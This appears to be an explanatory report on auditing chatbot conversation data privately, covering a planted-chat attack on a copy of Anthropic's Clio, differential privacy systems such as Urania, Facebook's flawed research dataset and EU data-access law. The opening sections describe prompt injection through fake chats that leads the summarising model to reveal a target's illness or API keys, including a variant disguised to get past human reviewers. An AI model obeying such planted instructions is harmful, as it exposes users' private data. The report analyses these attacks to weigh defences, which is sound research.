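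Across the four model families the researchers tried, the privacy grader flagged none of the 163 clusters that had revealed a target's illness, and it gave more than half of them a perfect 5. It found no names or addresses and rated an age, a gender and a common disease as too general to identify anyone. People once made the same mistake about zip codes and birth dates. The grader's 98% score in 2024 was therefore a poor predictor of how it would do against someone who already knew a few facts about the target.

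The researchers also tried to extract API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services, and recovered 56 out of 100. Each target chat had asked for its key to appear exactly as written, which made the keys easier to recover.

### Whether the attack would work on the real system

The researchers reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk but questioned whether anyone could carry out the attack. It mentioned possible defences, including better filtering of sensitive details and tighter limits on access to the system. Its August appendix explains its doubts more fully. Anthropic announces a study's dates only afterwards, so an outsider would not know when to plant fake chats or what question the study addressed. The fake chats would then have to be selected in the random sample, form a large enough cluster and get past human reviewers.

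Annamalai and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. They argue that the pilot gives outside researchers, or people they know, a motive to plant chats and knowledge of a study's design that other attackers would lack. They also doubt that the number of fake chats needed is a serious obstacle, citing Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report as evidence that malicious users already operate at that scale. To make the attack harder for human reviewers to spot, they disguised the illness in an innocuous sentence about writing a research paper. This version worked almost as often as the original on the Claude copy.

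Anthropic's best defence is random sampling, and it is stronger than it appears from the reply. If a study samples 1 conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to plant about 49,000 chats to expect 49 in the sample, which a determined group might manage. But the target's chat would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, however many fakes the attacker planted. Even with a 2% success rate after selection, the attack would work about once in 50,000 attempts. The attacker also could not control exactly how many fakes were sampled. If 60 were, the system would publish the cluster whether or not it included the target's chat.

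These odds would be reassuring to someone worried about a jealous colleague. They are less reassuring if an attacker doesn't care who the victim is and plants chats about hundreds of illnesses at once, although Annamalai and colleagues have not tested that attack.

The concern about an insider is valid. Anthropic's threat model considers an outsider who plants chats and, separately, a researcher who designs a malicious study, but not a researcher who does both. Someone who helped write the questions would already know them, and might easily guess the dates of the conversations to be studied. METR's study, for example, needed conversations from just before and just after the release of a new Claude model. A trial run on WildChat would reveal nothing suspicious, because the question itself could be innocent.

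Anthropic could settle much of this by letting an audit team attack a real run. The team would invent patients so that no real person was a target, plant fake chats around theirs, and check what the output revealed about them. Annamalai and colleagues would prefer differential privacy, which limits how much any one chat can affect the published result, however many fakes surround it, but makes the result somewhat less detailed.

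A simpler change would be to publish only answers chosen from a fixed list. A planted instruction can't easily reveal someone's illness in a table whose only entries are "consequential" and "high-stakes". Anthropic also recommends fixed answers for reliable counts, so the Stanford group could still have published its main percentages. The researchers would have lost the open-ended descriptions, the only part of the system where they can find something they had not thought to ask about.

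## Google's Urania system and differential privacy

The attack on the copy of Clio worked because one real conversation could decide whether a cluster appeared. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, so that any published result would be nearly as likely if one conversation were missing. A team at Google Research built Urania, which summarises chatbot conversations much as Clio does but provides this mathematical guarantee. In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested how useful the summaries remained after the noise was added.

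### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A randomised procedure M turns a dataset into a published result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, adding or removing one conversation can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ.

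Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Suppose a rival baker thinks there is a 50% chance that a dataset contains the conversation of Owen Pryce, the invented baker with the closed kitchen. If epsilon is 0.1 and delta is zero, no published result can justify raising that estimate above 52.5%. The limit rises to 73% for an epsilon of 1 and over 99% for an epsilon of 5. Real results usually reveal less than these worst cases. The limits hold whatever else the rival knows, even if the rival wrote every other conversation in the dataset.

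Delta (δ) allows for unlikely outcomes that break this limit. It has to be tiny because a procedure that published each conversation in full with a one-in-a-million probability would satisfy the definition with a delta of 0.000001. Given a million conversations, it would publish one on average.

### Adding noise to a count

Suppose 5,000 conversations in a dataset are about eviction. One conversation can change this count by at most 1. To hide any one conversation's effect, software adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The probability of adding x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|), so changing the true count by 1 changes the probability of any published value by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires.

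The chance that the noise is larger than t in either direction is e^(−εt). Setting this to 5% gives t = ln(20)/ε, or about 3/ε. With an epsilon of 0.1, the reported count is therefore within about 30 of the true count 95% of the time. A true count of 5,000 would usually come out between 4,970 and 5,030, a negligible error of at most 0.6%. A true count of 20 would usually come out between −10 and 50, so the reader would learn almost nothing from it.

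The amount of noise depends on how much one conversation can change the answer. It does not grow with the dataset, so large counts stay fairly accurate. Facebook and researchers who work with tax records have each released a dataset with added noise.

### Why questions use up a budget

If an outsider could ask for the same count 100 times, with fresh noise each time, the average of the answers would usually be within 3 of the truth, because averaging cancels most of the noise. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the epsilons, so 100 answers at 0.1 each have a total epsilon of 10. A privacy budget is a limit on that total. To stay within a total of 0.1, a data holder would have to give each of the 100 questions an epsilon of 0.001, and the noise in each answer would reach about 3,000.

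If the data holder divides the conversations into groups so that each conversation belongs to only one, publishing a noisy count for every group uses no more of the privacy budget than publishing a single count. Further work on a noisy result uses none of the budget, as long as nobody goes back to the original data.

### One conversation or one person

Urania protects each conversation separately, which is weaker than protecting a person. Someone with a chronic illness, for example, might mention it in dozens of conversations. For a person with 100 conversations in the data, an epsilon of 0.1 per conversation can add up to 10, which would allow their data to change the probability of a given result by a factor of about 22,000 (e^10). Having 100 conversations is not unusual, since the volunteers who exported their ChatGPT histories averaged several hundred.

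*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) shows how to protect all of a user's conversations together by capping each user's total contribution. If the cap is 1 and a user's conversations add up to 10, the software divides that user's contribution by 10 before adding noise. In tests on Amazon and Yelp reviews, two of the three versions of the method still kept nearly all the information about the most common themes.

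The cap makes misuse harder to study, because a person who asked for help with a thousand scams would count no more than a person who asked once.

### From conversations to keywords

Urania never shows the model that writes the summaries any text from a conversation. Pryce's chat would go through these steps:

1. *Keyword list.* In one version, a language model suggests three to five keywords for each conversation. Software counts how many conversations produced each keyword, adds noise and keeps only keywords above a threshold. A model then trims the list to about 200. "Food safety" might survive, but the name of Pryce's bakery almost certainly would not.
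2. *Private clustering.* As in Clio, a model summarises each conversation in a sentence, and k-means groups the embeddings of those sentences. Urania's version of k-means adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres. The record of which conversation went where stays inside the system.
3. *Cluster sizes.* Software adds noise to each cluster's size and skips any cluster that then falls below a minimum.
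4. *Keyword histograms.* For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five relevant keywords from the list. Software counts them, adds noise to every count and keeps the highest.
5. *Summary.* A model receives only the surviving keywords and writes a title and a two-sentence description.

The noise can occasionally make an empty cluster appear to meet the minimum size. Urania then gives it random keywords, and the last model describes a group of conversations that does not exist.

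### Why the language model cannot break the guarantee

The privacy guarantee comes from noise added to the cluster centres, cluster sizes and keyword counts. Each has its own epsilon, and Liu and colleagues prove that the whole procedure is differentially private with an epsilon equal to the sum of the three. Drawing the keyword list from the private conversations adds to this total, but using public conversations does not, and they tried a public list based on WildChat.

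Language models read the conversations to choose keywords, and they may choose badly. An attacker could also plant an instruction in their own chat that makes the model choose absurd keywords for it. But the system accepts at most five keywords per conversation, all from the fixed list, and it processes each conversation separately, so the planted instruction cannot affect how the model reads Pryce's. Even if the model disregarded its instructions and chose keywords to reveal that Pryce's wife was in hospital, it could only add 1 to the count for a word like "hospital", and the noise is large enough to hide that. The model that writes the summary never sees private information, so it cannot leak any.

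This guarantee is a much better basis for privacy than asking a model to leave out personal details. It still depends on ordinary software to enforce the limit of five and generate the noise correctly. It also covers only what the system publishes, and the company still holds the raw conversations, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

The limit of five also has a drawback. Since one conversation can change five counts, each count needs five times as much noise as it would if a conversation could change only one. With an epsilon of 1 for the keywords, if nobody in a cluster used any of 200 listed keywords, the highest noisy count would typically be about 25. A keyword that nobody used can therefore easily outrank one that 20 conversations share.

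### The comparison with a simplified Clio

Anthropic had not published Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues built a simplified version without its privacy grading. They ran both systems on LMSYS-Chat-1M, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model. They treated the simplified Clio's topics as the right answers and measured how many of them Urania also found. A language model also compared pairs of summaries for the same conversation and chose the better one.

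| Epsilon for clustering | Epsilon for keyword counts | Total epsilon | Topics Urania also found | Comparisons in which the model preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | Unlimited | 91% | Not reported |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |

The epsilon totals include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list. Liu and colleagues label the last row "high privacy", which overstates the protection, because an epsilon of 5 still allows the chance of a result to change by a factor of up to 148. Even with that modest protection, Urania lost 92% of the topics.

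The clustering caused much of the loss. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest, and some of the noisy cluster centres were so far from any real conversation that none joined them. Between the two weakest settings, the number of clusters fell by only 11%, but the share of topics found fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which kinds, and an auditor would want to know that. Using a keyword list suggested by a language model raised the share of topics found from 46% to 59% at the same clustering and histogram settings.

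The model's preference for Urania's summaries is weak evidence of their quality. When the same kind of judge scored the summaries separately, both systems' summaries averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues think human judges might be more sensitive to this loss of detail than a model is.

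Another test measured privacy directly, using a set of 100 invented conversations. In half of 200 runs, the set included a sensitive conversation about health. A simple detector searched the published summaries for one resembling that conversation to predict whether it had been included. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the detector scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania.

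This result is weak evidence. With 100 runs of each kind, each score typically varies by about 0.04 by chance, which could easily explain the gap. The detector barely worked even against the system without noise. Urania ran with an epsilon of 21, which allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of about 1.3 billion, so the theorem's guarantee was also weak.

### The attack on Urania

Annamalai and colleagues gave Urania a harder test by running their fake-chat attack against it. One of them, Peter Kairouz of Google, had also worked on Urania. They deliberately made their copy of Urania easy to attack by having it describe clusters of any size and by including every age, gender and disease from the targets' chats in its keyword list. The table shows how often the attacker was right when naming a disease, for copies built with different models.

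| Models running the copy | Urania, epsilon 25 | Urania, epsilon 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

The attack's main strength against Clio was that the attacker could trust the diseases that appeared. Urania's noise protected people by sometimes causing it to list a disease that nobody in the cluster had mentioned, so the attacker could no longer rely on the answers.

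Epsilons of 25 and 50 are both far too high to provide much of a formal guarantee, and Annamalai and colleagues chose them mainly for comparison with Clio's privacy grader. The noise at 25 therefore protected privacy more in practice than the guarantee required, but the noise at 50 was clearly not enough, at least for Qwen. They did not test epsilons low enough for the guarantee itself to be reassuring, and they assumed that each user had only one conversation.

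### Successors in 2026

Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *CALLIOPE*, dropped the noisy clustering that had made Urania lose so many topics. Their system, Calliope, counts keywords across all the conversations, adds noise to the counts and gives the most common keywords to a language model, which proposes topics. A model then sorts each conversation into a topic, and the process repeats inside each topic to find subtopics. They compared Calliope with Urania on six public datasets, such as bank customers' questions and film reviews, with epsilons of 0.1, 1 and 10. Urania's results worsened quickly at the lower epsilons, while Calliope mostly produced broader topics. Calliope costs more to run, at about $175 for the largest dataset against $40 for Urania.

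If the noise removes every keyword, Calliope's model proposes topics from its general knowledge. These topics could mislead an auditor because they would look sensible but would be guesses about what people discuss.

Razeghi's system measures concepts chosen in advance, such as "long wait times", instead of searching for topics. This allows comparisons between months, which are difficult when each run creates new clusters. A separate checker rejects any summary that contradicts the published numbers, but it cannot verify that those numbers are close to the true values because it receives only the noisy version.

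Google has also used Urania on its own customers' conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images. The researchers sorted these into about 800 clusters without looking at any images or prompts. Nearly 80% of the conversations about social and viral images involved people, and Rembrandt was the artist users named most often.

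The total epsilon for the study was at most 0.04, far stricter than any setting in the 2025 tests. Random sampling helps keep epsilon low because most conversations never enter the analysis. For example, if Google sampled 1 conversation in 100 and analysed the sample with an epsilon of 1.6, the overall epsilon would be just under 0.04. The limit again applies to one conversation, so for someone with 100 image conversations it could rise to 4.

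Tucker-Ray and colleagues describe their results as directional, because the noise rules out precise comparisons and they could not read conversations to check the model's labels. They also analysed only text, so if a user uploaded two pictures and typed "make this look like this", the system would have had little information about what the user wanted.

### What an auditor could find

An auditor could use a system like this to estimate very accurately how many people ask a chatbot about medication. Rare harms are much harder to count. In the copyright case against OpenAI, the company's expert found 24 verbatim matches in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. With an epsilon of 0.1, the published count would usually fall between −6 and 54, so the auditor could not tell 24 matches from none.

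There are two ways to improve that answer. One is to use an epsilon of 1 for this question. The reported count would then usually fall between 21 and 27, which is usable, but the question would use as much of the privacy budget as ten ordinary ones. The other is to search more conversations. About 12,000 matches would be expected in 10 billion conversations, so noise of 30 would barely matter. But the search would have to be extremely accurate, because wrongly flagging one conversation in a million would add 10,000 false matches.

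Both solutions require the auditor to know what to look for. Discovering an unexpected harm is harder, because a keyword describing it must first get onto the list. Under Urania's formula, with an epsilon of 1, a delta of one in a million and five keywords per conversation, a keyword must appear in about 66 conversations to have an even chance of making the list. A keyword that appeared in 40 would have a chance of about 1 in 400, so if 40 people had received instructions for making a weapon, an auditor who wasn't already looking for this would probably not discover it. Similarly, when Razeghi planted only a few records about a chosen concept, the concept rarely appeared in the results.

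The system cannot show the auditor individual conversations, however much data it has. A quotation from a single chat could not appear if that chat were missing, so differential privacy allows the system to publish it only with a probability of δ or less. To learn what the chatbot told someone, the auditor would have to read the conversation under another arrangement, such as a review room.

The noise would also help a company that wanted to hide something. At an epsilon of 0.1, noise often changes a count by more than 20, so if the company removed 20 embarrassing conversations before the analysis, the auditor could not detect it from the published figure. Asking the company to run the analysis again would use up more of the privacy budget.

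## Facebook's data for researchers and the European right of access

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had shared with at least 110 social scientists left out about half of its American users. The company had added noise to the data to protect users' privacy and required researchers to work on its own servers, but neither measure could reveal that the data was incomplete. European law now gives some researchers a right to data from the largest online services, and from January 2027 that right will cover at least part of ChatGPT.

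### A two-month job that took twenty

In March 2018 Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, asked Facebook executives to share more data with academics and left without a commitment. A few days later a scandal broke over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's quiz app. Facebook soon called King, according to FA Magazine's *If you're a Facebook user, you're a research subject*.

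King and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, set up Social Science One, an organisation that would choose which researchers received Facebook's data. Facebook agreed to have no say in the choice and no right to approve findings before publication. Preparing the data took twenty months, though King and Persily recall in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had expected it to take about two.

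Much of the delay came from disagreement over privacy law. Facebook sometimes argued that EU data protection rules and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission barred researchers from analysing data on individuals, even after de-identification or aggregation. King and Persily disagreed, but they conceded that Facebook, unlike them, had paid a $5 billion fine. They had thought it would be enough to release totals for each link, vet the researchers and monitor their analyses.

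The partners first planned to protect people by blurring the records (k-anonymity). *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) describes how they dropped this plan after privacy specialists objected that it guaranteed very little. Facebook's lawyers accepted differential privacy, which King and Persily called "a technological solution to a political problem". By the release in February 2020, Facebook had spent more than $11 million on the project and assigned over 20 full-time staff to it (Facebook, 2020).

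### What the dataset contained

The dataset covered 38 million web addresses shared on Facebook between January 2017 and July 2019. For each address, it counted how many people had viewed, clicked, liked or shared the link, and split the counts by country, month, age bracket and gender. For Americans, it also split them by political leaning, which Facebook calculated on a five-point scale from the pages each user followed. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* puts the total at about 635 billion rows, or nearly 17,000 for each address. Many of these rows covered months with no activity on the link, so they held only noise.

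Facebook included a link only if users had shared it publicly at least about 100 times. It added a little noise to that count too, so the cut-off was not exact.

The noise in the other counts protected single actions, such as one person's click on one link. Most people had taken so few actions that it also protected everything they did. According to Ted's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, 99% of users had an epsilon of 0.41 or less for any one type of action, such as clicking, and 96.6% had 1.69 or less for all types together. For these users, leaving out all of a person's clicks could change the chance of any result by a factor of at most about 1.5, and leaving out all their actions could change it by a factor of at most about 5.4, apart from a delta of 1 in 100,000. These are decent guarantees, and much stronger than those in most of the early tests of Urania. The heaviest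 users had less protection, and Kifer and colleagues considered the arrangement a compromise that Facebook should improve on.

Researchers could query the data only on Facebook's servers and could not download a copy. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner also had to send Facebook their paper, *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (2021), before publication so that the company could check it for privacy problems. Facebook asked for no changes.

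### What researchers could estimate

The data was very good for large totals. Bailey and colleagues estimated that links to Fox News had received between 22.2 and 22.3 billion views from American users over three years. *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021) found the noise low enough to estimate how popular French news sources were. Small totals were much less certain. Fact-checkers had rated 130 links from one obscure website as false, and Bailey and colleagues could establish only that those links had between 556,000 and 2 million views.

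Noise can also distort a comparison between two columns. Suppose a researcher plots the shares of each link against its views to see how strongly the two are related. Noise in the view counts scatters the points sideways, which flattens the line fitted to them. If the noise varies as much as the true counts do, the line will be only half as steep as it should be. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King, 2022) shows how to correct for this. The method works because Facebook disclosed how much noise it had added, but the corrected estimates have wider margins of error.

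The noise made some counts negative, and Facebook deliberately left them that way. Changing them to zero would have biased totals upward, because it would have removed noise that lowered the totals but kept the noise that raised them.

The rule about 100 public shares biased the dataset in a way that correcting for noise could not fix. *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022) compared the dataset with a representative sample of Americans' browsing from the audience-measurement company Nielsen. Fake news made up 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in Nielsen's sample in December 2018, but 10% in the original Facebook dataset. People were more likely to publicly share fake news than other links they saw, so more of it passed the threshold.

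The dataset did not show who had first posted a link, and it contained no data on posts without links. Researchers also could not follow one person from month to month to see whether reading false stories changed what that person read later.

### The missing half

In August 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, compared the dataset with figures that Facebook had published about its most popular posts. The two did not match, and he told the company. On September 10 Facebook apologised to the researchers on a conference call.

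Facebook had accidentally left out of the data every American user whose political leaning it could not estimate. Alba (2021), who broke the story in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, explained that these users had not engaged with enough political pages. They made up about half of Facebook's American users and, according to *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), more than half of the engagement. Data from other countries was not affected.

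King told The Washington Post (*Facebook admits it bungled data it shared with social scientists*, 2021) that dozens of papers had relied on the dataset since February 2020. Bailey and colleagues had published their paper two weeks before the announcement. They found that older and more conservative Americans were more likely to see potential misinformation, but that people who saw it were about equally likely to click on it regardless of age or politics. They added a note that these results described only the half of users with a political score. In *Cracking Open the News Feed* (2021), Guess, Aslett and colleagues used the same dataset to map what Americans shared.

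Allen and colleagues reran their analysis on corrected data. The estimated share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%, so the dataset overstated that share about threefold instead of fourfold. Their main conclusion about the sharing threshold still held.

Smith (2021), in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*, reported that one researcher apparently worried that Facebook was undermining the research on purpose. That seems unlikely, because the missing users clicked on less fake news than the others, so the error made Facebook look worse than it was. But an error that made the company look better could have gone undetected for just as long.

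### Why the safeguards did not help

Neither Facebook's access rules nor the noise ensured that Facebook had extracted the right data. The rules limited what researchers could do with it. The noise was random and centred on zero, so it mostly cancelled out in large totals, whereas leaving out half the users pushed every American total in the same direction.

The published margins of error accounted only for the noise. Bailey and colleagues' range for Fox News was less than half a percent wide. If the missing users accounted for half of all views, the true figure was about 44 billion, far outside that range.

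Keeping the data on Facebook's servers probably made mistakes harder to find. Bailey and colleagues noticed that the dataset had grown since its public description, but without an earlier copy they could not check exactly what had changed. Cody Buntain, another researcher in the group, told The Washington Post that richer data would have let them find the error sooner through routine checks.

In its FAQ, Meta discourages researchers from combining the dataset with outside sources to work out true totals. Its reason, that the outside sources count different things, is fair. CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking popular posts, covered only some of the accounts that post publicly, for example. But Giglietto found the error through an outside comparison. Such a comparison is too rough to reveal whether a total is off by 5%, but researchers can easily use it to detect that data for half the country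 is missing.

Facebook might have prevented this by publishing a count of the American users behind the dataset, which researchers could have compared with the user numbers it gave investors. The noise needed to protect everyone would have made no real difference to a count in the hundreds of millions. Facebook would have had to take the count from the finished extract rather than from the plan for it.

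### A legal right to ask

Persily called the error "a fundamental breach of promises" and said governments should force companies to share data securely with independent researchers. The European Union was already drafting such a rule. Its Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population.

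Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two kinds of access. For data that is already public on a service, such as public posts, they do not need a regulator's approval, and non-profit groups qualify as well as universities. For a company's internal data, a regulator must first approve them as "vetted researchers". To qualify, they must:

- belong to a university or another research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work
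- show that they can keep the data secure and that they need it for the study
- study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, minors or public health, or how well a company is reducing those risks
- publish the results free of charge

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Its examples of what researchers may request go well beyond the Facebook dataset. They include individual users' histories of what they saw and did, the data behind recommendations, and the results of companies' tests of new features.

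A psychologist in Lisbon, for instance, might want to know whether ChatGPT's search feature sends teenagers who ask about dieting to websites that promote eating disorders. OpenAI's European subsidiary is in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would decide on the request for data.

1. The psychologist applies through an EU website and explains what data she needs and how she will protect it. If she wants personal data, she must also show that she complies with data protection law. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* warns that this can require a formal assessment of the risks to users.
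2. She can send the application to the Portuguese regulator, which makes a first assessment and passes it on. The Irish regulator expects a great many applications, because so many large companies have their European headquarters there.
3. If the Irish regulator approves, it sends OpenAI a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and the form of access. It may require a secure processing environment, which VBB's *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025) defines as a physical or virtual environment with the means to ensure compliance with EU law. A review room could qualify, and so could a remote server like Facebook's.
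4. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

The regulator weighs users' privacy when deciding on the form of access, and companies cannot object on that ground separately. A company can therefore no longer delay a project for twenty months because of its own cautious reading of privacy law. The main disputes are likely to be over trade secrets, since nearly everything inside an AI company is arguably confidential.

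The Act does less about incomplete data. A company must document the data it supplies, and it risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it breaks the rules. That should make engineers more careful, but Facebook's incomplete dataset also came with a full codebook, and somebody still has to notice that the data does not match it. Regulators may be able to help, because Article 40 lets them demand data to check compliance. A regulator could count the users in a company's own database and compare the result with what the researchers received.

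### The first year

Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since October 29, 2025, when the delegated regulation took effect. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results, reduce clicks to news sites and so threaten media diversity. Vetted access therefore already covers a generative AI product, through the search engine that contains it.

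In December 2025 the European Commission imposed the best-known penalty so far, fining X (formerly Twitter) €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public posts. In July 2026 it accepted X's compliance plan and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Researchers may therefore have to wait until January 2027 for access that the Act has required since 2023. Internal data is more sensitive than public posts, so companies will presumably resist sharing it at least as hard.

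Platforms can also dispute what data they must provide, because neither the Act nor the delegated regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by taking the word to mean anonymised, aggregated datasets that they have defined in advance. The 2020 Facebook release was a dataset of this kind. Such datasets would be useless to a researcher who needs to read what a chatbot told a suicidal teenager.

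### What ChatGPT's designation opens

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot to come under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU, more than three times the threshold. The Act has no category for AI services, as *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) notes, so ChatGPT qualified because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

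Access to public data will probably help little here, because most ChatGPT conversations are private. Vetted access could help much more. A researcher could request data on which sources ChatGPT's search feature cites on vaccines or elections and how it ranks them, and perhaps de-identified conversations in which it gave bad answers. OpenAI would not be free to choose the researchers or their questions, whereas Anthropic was in the pilot with Claude. But a study would have to concern a systemic risk in Europe. The Stanford group's research on how people work with Claude might well not qualify, and METR's research on how much time coding agents save almost certainly would not.

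It is still unsettled how much of ChatGPT the right covers, since many conversations never use the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but they do not treat the chat function as designated on its own. They think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If that argument fails, the psychologist in Lisbon might receive only the conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web, and her data would omit a teenager who got dangerous dieting advice straight from the model.

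## Clean rooms and secure enclaves

*How People Use ChatGPT* compares users with different educations and occupations. ChatGPT's logs don't record either, so Chatterji and colleagues used a clean room to link a sample of users to outside data on both.

### The clean room for ChatGPT

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here’s What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* reports that an outside vendor held the data and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries that returned aggregates. Each group had to include at least 100 users, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A query about 12 Latin teachers would therefore return no result.

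The researchers never read the messages either. OpenAI removed identifying details, and language models then labelled each message by topic and whether it was for work. Joining these labels to the outside data showed that users with graduate degrees sent 48% of their messages for work, compared with 37% for users without a bachelor's degree (PPC Land, *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth*).

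Two percentages like these identify nobody. But a minimum group size is not enough to protect people, because someone can subtract one result from another. Suppose a small hospital has 101 users, only one of whom is a surgeon. One query shows that all 101 sent 2,020 messages about medication, and another shows that the 100 who are not surgeons sent 1,980. Both groups meet the minimum, but the difference reveals that the surgeon sent 40. Whoever approves the queries has to notice such pairs, which gets harder as the list of past queries grows. Differential privacy would hide the difference by adding random noise to the results.

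Readers of the study have to trust several things that the clean room does not establish, including that the vendor matched users to the right people and that the matched users resemble the rest. If the vendor had given a fifth of users a random stranger's degree status, the true gap between the two groups would be about 14 points instead of 11, because random mismatches make groups look more alike. If the vendor could find lawyers more easily than cleaners, its sample of people without degrees would be unrepresentative.

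Readers also have to trust OpenAI's sample of messages and the model that labelled them. Six of the seven authors held positions at OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* states in its first pages that Harvard's ethics board approved the study and that the code is available on request. However, the code is of limited use to someone who cannot run it on the data.

The next study of this kind relied on the company even more. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) linked ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to job titles and to the finances of American public companies. Their analysis of workers' roles covered 1,764 organisations and about 17.4 million messages. No researcher manually read an individual customer's messages. They found that early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. The two academic authors worked as paid contractors for OpenAI.

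The paper compares a random sample of the public companies that used ChatGPT Enterprise with 11,784 that apparently did not. OpenAI used a sample to avoid revealing commercially sensitive information. This is reasonable and should not bias the comparison if the sample was drawn fairly, but readers cannot tell from the paper how many public companies are customers.

Microsoft has a similar arrangement without an outside vendor. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) describes an "eyes-off" environment in which software analysed 105,000 conversations with Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work. Nobody could open the raw conversations, and Microsoft's own privacy reviewers had to approve percentages before they left the environment. The study excluded schools, universities and data that Microsoft must keep inside the EU, so a European regulator would learn little from it about European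 users.

### The FTC's warning

Clean rooms became popular in advertising. A newspaper and a grocery shop might use one to find out how many of the newspaper's subscribers bought a product after seeing an advertisement for it, without either company giving the other its customer list. The Markup's *What Are Data Clean Rooms* (2023) explains that a clean room is a scheme for sharing data between servers, not a physical room.

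In November 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that most clean-room services "are not privacy preserving" by default. They wrote that clean rooms do not automatically prevent improper disclosure, and do not excuse a company from the law or from its promises to customers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Questions Data Clean Room Privacy Promises* highlights the danger that a company will buy the right software but configure it badly. AdExchanger's *The FTC Thinks Data Clean Rooms May Have A Few Dusty Corners* notes that the warning has limited legal force because it was a staff blog post, not an enforcement action.

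The warning is correct, and it applies to AI companies as well as grocers. In the ChatGPT study, the minimum of 100 users and the approval of queries protected people. If the minimum had been one user and queries had needed no approval, the same software would have protected them little more than a shared database would.

### How a secure enclave works

A clean room's users must trust the people who run it to enforce the rules. A secure enclave moves much of that trust to hardware, since even the machine's operator cannot see inside it. The enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed statement showing which software it is running.

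Suppose a medicines regulator wants to know how often a company's chatbot recommends dangerous doses. The regulator has written a program to search the chatbot's conversation logs, but does not want the company to see it, because the company could adjust the chatbot to pass. The company will not hand over the logs. An enclave could run the search without either side seeing the other's material. The steps below follow the protocol in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), which was designed for testing models but would work in much the same way for logs.

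1. *Start.* The enclave starts from basic software that both sides have inspected. It creates two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt something for the enclave, but only the enclave has the private key that decrypts it.
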